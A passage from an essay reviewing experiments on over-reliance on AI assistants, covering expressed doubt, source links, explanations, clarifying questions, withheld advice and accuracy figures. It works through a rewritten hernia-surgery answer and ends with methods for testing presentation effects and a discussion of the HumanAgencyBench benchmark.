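*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment on medical questions by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, had better results. The AI answered half of the eight questions correctly, and participants could look up anything they liked. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

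| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half the answers began "It's not clear, but" or similar | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Half the answers began "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes, and it didn't reduce their accuracy when the AI was right. This is surprising because the researchers attached the phrases to answers at random, so someone who discounted every doubtful answer would have rejected right answers along with wrong ones. But people who read "I'm not sure" reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the doubtful answers, compared with 23.0% of the others. The phrase probably helped by prompting people to check, which let them find out which answers were wrong. It would help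 less if someone had no time to check or couldn't understand what they found.

First-person doubt lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but the impersonal version did not, so a company that wants people to return has a reason to choose the weaker, impersonal wording. A few participants also thought the AI was expressing doubt to avoid liability, or because its makers had restricted medical advice. If an assistant added "I'm not sure" to every answer, more users would presumably read it as a disclaimer.

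### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

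| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered their agreement with wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. When people saw links and an explanation together, as they often do with real assistants, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

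The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the assistant was wrong. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The sources mostly contained accurate information even when the assistant's answer was false, so links to pages that repeat the assistant's mistake would not offer the same protection.

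Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions therefore helped some people reject wrong answers.

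An assistant could generate several answers to the same question and show where they differ. If one answer puts the yearly risk of a hernia emergency at 2 in 1,000 and another at 20 in 1,000, the roofer should see both figures and know to ask the surgeon. This method is extrapolated from the Brazil question, and it would fail whenever the model repeats the same mistake in every answer.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

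Explanations have a poor record in this research, and Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a persuasive reason. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as the original problem takes to solve. In money terms, one could write their idea as:

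value of checking = chance the answer is wrong × chance a check reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that an assistant is wrong about a £1,000 deposit, and a check would catch 80% of such errors. Checking is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40. That justifies ten minutes reading the lease but perhaps not a day reading case law. The tenant would check too little if the assistant's fluent answer led them to think the chance of an error was only 1%.

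Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. In the first of five experiments, 340 people chose which of four exits was the real one, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlight made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and people chose the right exit more often. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is far quicker than solving a maze that size. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

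Medical claims rarely come with evidence that a patient can easily check. Financial claims more often do. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot could have shown investors the short calculation for each fund so that they could check it themselves. An assistant that has read the roofer's scan report could quote the line it is relying on, and the roofer could compare the quotation with the report without knowing anything about the model. However, people may check the arithmetic or the quotation and overlook a bad assumption behind it.

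### Clarifying questions

People leave out symptoms and legal facts, which seems a good reason for an assistant to ask questions before it answers. The questions also affect how carefully people read the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half received a plan straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a requirement.

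| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased reliance on good and bad plans by about the same amount, and people became no better at telling them apart. People who had answered questions felt better understood by the assistant and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in it was no higher. They were also most likely to miss mistakes in the areas the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of plans with such a fault, compared with 43% of plans with a fault in another area. For example, a participant might choose to install the lock personally and then receive a plan that respected this choice but had the lock arriving a week too late.

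Asking questions can still be worthwhile despite these figures. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the plans fitted people's preferences better and fewer people asked for changes on those grounds. Questions can also prevent mistakes, as they did in the interviewing versions of Google's symptom assistant. If 20 of every 100 answers are faulty without questions, and people accept 39% of the faulty ones, they accept about eight. If questions reduce the faulty answers to 15 but people accept 52% of them, they still accept about eight. At these rates, people accept fewer faulty answers only if questions prevent more than a quarter of the errors.

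Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should do extra checks on the parts of an answer that its questions covered, and prompt users to compare the answer with their own requirements. They cite an earlier experiment in which questions that made people reason about an AI's claims helped them spot the flawed claims. A question after the answer may therefore protect people better than one before it, though an assistant still needs to ask about symptoms before answering. Users will need this help, since in a pilot for the smart-lock experiment, 21 people each saw one plan containing a factual error and only one of them identified it.

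### Withholding help

An assistant could also give advice only when it is likely to be useful, so that people do not tire of it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as picking a credit card or planning for retirement. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions.

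The researchers counted how many people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two problems, where both groups received advice. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% switched if the AI had always given advice and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, the shares were 73.4% and 68.1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were, but did not vary measurably with their actual accuracy before seeing advice.

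Confident people who received constant advice seem to have grown tired of it. On problems they had initially got wrong, they took the AI's advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those whose AI sometimes withheld advice kept taking it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing each suggestion against one's own opinion. Confident participants did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about two percentage points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

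All the advice was sound, and the AI withheld it at random, so the experiment provides no evidence about over-reliance. An assistant that is sometimes wrong might also make confident people more receptive to its mistakes. Withholding advice also deprives people who know little about money of guidance they would have used. A developer could withhold more from users who describe themselves as experienced, but those who overestimate their skill would then receive the least help.

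### Feedback on accuracy

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people stop following an AI that was always wrong, but real users seldom get feedback in time. A developer could partly make up for this by publishing how often an assistant has been right about each kind of question. In 2019, Ming Yin and colleagues found that a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it, and that the effect depends on the accuracy they then observe.

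The accuracy figure has to be specific to the kind of question. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of questions on common hernias and 60% of questions on rare complications, and one question in 20 concerns a complication. Its overall accuracy is then about 93%, a figure that would badly mislead the roofer whose bulge has just become hard. Specific figures should reduce reliance where the assistant is weak without changing it elsewhere, but that is an inference from the puzzle experiments. To show the right figure, the assistant must also recognise which kind of question it is answering.

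### Asking what matters to the user

The roofer could know every risk exactly and still not know which option to choose. Questions about the roofer's values can help with this in a way that sources and expressions of doubt can't. In 2021, Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials of exercises in patient decision aids that ask people to rate what matters to them. They found that the exercises reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their values by about 4 percentage points. The benefit is small, but it was measured in randomised trials of health decisions, and few other measures have evidence that strong.

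Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask follow-up questions, which makes it both more useful and more dangerous. "Would you accept a small risk of lasting pain to be rid of the bulge?" invites a different answer from "How would you cope at work if the pain never went away?", though both mention the same trade-off. Since conversations with language models can temporarily shift people's priorities, an assistant should ask about both sides in the same way and let the user correct its summary. Asking people about their values doesn't reduce over-reliance on false facts, and it could increase it if it makes them feel as well understood as the clarifying questions did.

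### The surgery answer, rewritten

Below is a more balanced version of the answer that changed the roofer's mind. Its figures come from a trial by Robert Fitzgibbons and colleagues of 720 men whose groin hernias caused few or no symptoms, and from international guidelines published in 2018.

| Part | What the roofer would read | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risks | "Each year, about 2 in 1,000 men who wait need emergency treatment for trapped bowel. About 100 in 1,000 people who have the repair are left with troublesome pain." | Experiments |
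| Paired frames | "So about 998 in 1,000 get through a year of waiting without that emergency, and about 900 in 1,000 have the repair without troublesome lasting pain." | Inference from framing experiments |
| Best case for surgery | "It removes the bulge, and you can choose a quiet time at work. About two-thirds of men who start by waiting have surgery within ten years anyway, most often because of pain." | Experiments on other decisions |
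| Best case for waiting | "It avoids time off heavy work and the risk of lasting pain for now. After two years, men who waited were not clearly in more pain than men who had surgery." | Experiments on other decisions |
| What would change the picture | "Groin hernias trap bowel more often in women. Go to hospital immediately if the bulge becomes hard and painful and won't go back in, or if you start vomiting." | Inference |
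| What matters to the patient | "Which would bother you more: losing wages now, or not knowing whether you will need the operation later?" | Trials of decision aids |

The evidence is firmest for stating absolute risks. Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane in 2011 and found that people considered a treatment more effective, and were more easily persuaded to use it, when they read about relative reductions in risk rather than absolute ones. "Surgery halves your risk" sounds impressive whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

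An assistant can describe an outcome in two ways, such as the chance of survival and the chance of death, because the lung cancer experiments showed that this wording can affect choices. The reader then sees both descriptions, although the first or more vivid one may still have more influence. Setting out the case for each option is similar to the evidence-only support that helped people price houses, but the house prices had correct answers and the roofer's choice may not.

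The warning about a hard, painful bulge is a recommendation, as it should be in an emergency. The question about wages comes last so that the roofer will reread the risks rather than assume the assistant has already taken care of everything. That placement is a guess based on the clarifying-question experiment. The answer is also much longer than a bare recommendation, and many participants in Bean and colleagues' trial failed to use correct information that an assistant had given them.

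### How a developer could test the answer

The rewritten answer still puts surgery first. A developer could test whether order matters by randomly giving each patient one of four versions, which vary whether surgery or waiting comes first and whether the people harmed or the people not harmed come first. All four contain the same facts, so if patients choose surgery more often with one version than another, the presentation has influenced them. The developer can conclude this without knowing which option is best for any patient.

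The test needs enough people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups in which about half choose surgery, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a difference of 17 percentage points, the size of the original lung cancer effect, requires about 140 people per group, and detecting a difference of 5 points requires 1,600. That is a lot for a hospital trial but very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the largest developers could look for influences that no academic team has the resources to find. They would need to get patients' consent and have doctors review every version first.

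An assistant could pass this test and still steer people. For example, if it never mentioned lasting pain, patients would choose surgery equally often in every version. The developer therefore also needs a comparison group that reads a balanced decision aid written and checked by experts. Suppose 55% choose surgery after talking to the assistant and 42% after reading the aid. If the assistant's patients also know less about lasting pain, or more often choose against priorities they stated beforehand, the assistant has probably distorted their decisions. If they know as much and their choices match their priorities as well, the aid may be slanted instead.

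Patients should type their own questions in such a trial, because an assistant may give a balanced answer to a well-written prompt and a lopsided one to a message a worried patient writes at midnight. Testing for over-reliance requires some wrong answers, which researchers can ethically plant only in imaginary cases. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for these tests, because people liked the clarifying questions that made them less careful and disliked the forcing designs that protected them. Simulating patients with language models costs even less, but the simulations failed to predict how real people would do in Bean and colleagues' trial.

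### Benchmarks for user agency

Researchers have also built automatic tests of whether assistants leave people in control of their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. The researchers used one language model to write 500 test messages for each of six behaviours and another to grade the replies of 25 assistants. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault.

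| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks a crucial detail | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | An odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | One false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
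| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. They scored 59.5% for deferring important decisions, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to today's assistants. The typical reply to a plea for a decision expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway, much like the approved answer about Acme shares in OpenAI's rules.

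The automatic grading is reasonable but limited. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the grader agreed with their average score better than individual people did. The raters often disagreed with one another, though, so people may not agree on what supporting agency means. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target.

A developer who ignored that advice could make an assistant worse. The benchmark gives credit for clarifying questions, which made people less careful in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. It also gives credit for handing important decisions back to the user, which suits an open choice about surgery better than a request for help from someone with a trapped bowel. Each test is a single message from an imaginary user, so it doesn't measure whether a real person learned anything, noticed a mistake or chose differently. None of the six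 behaviours concerns which true facts an answer includes or how much space it gives them, so an assistant could get full marks and still give an unbalanced answer.
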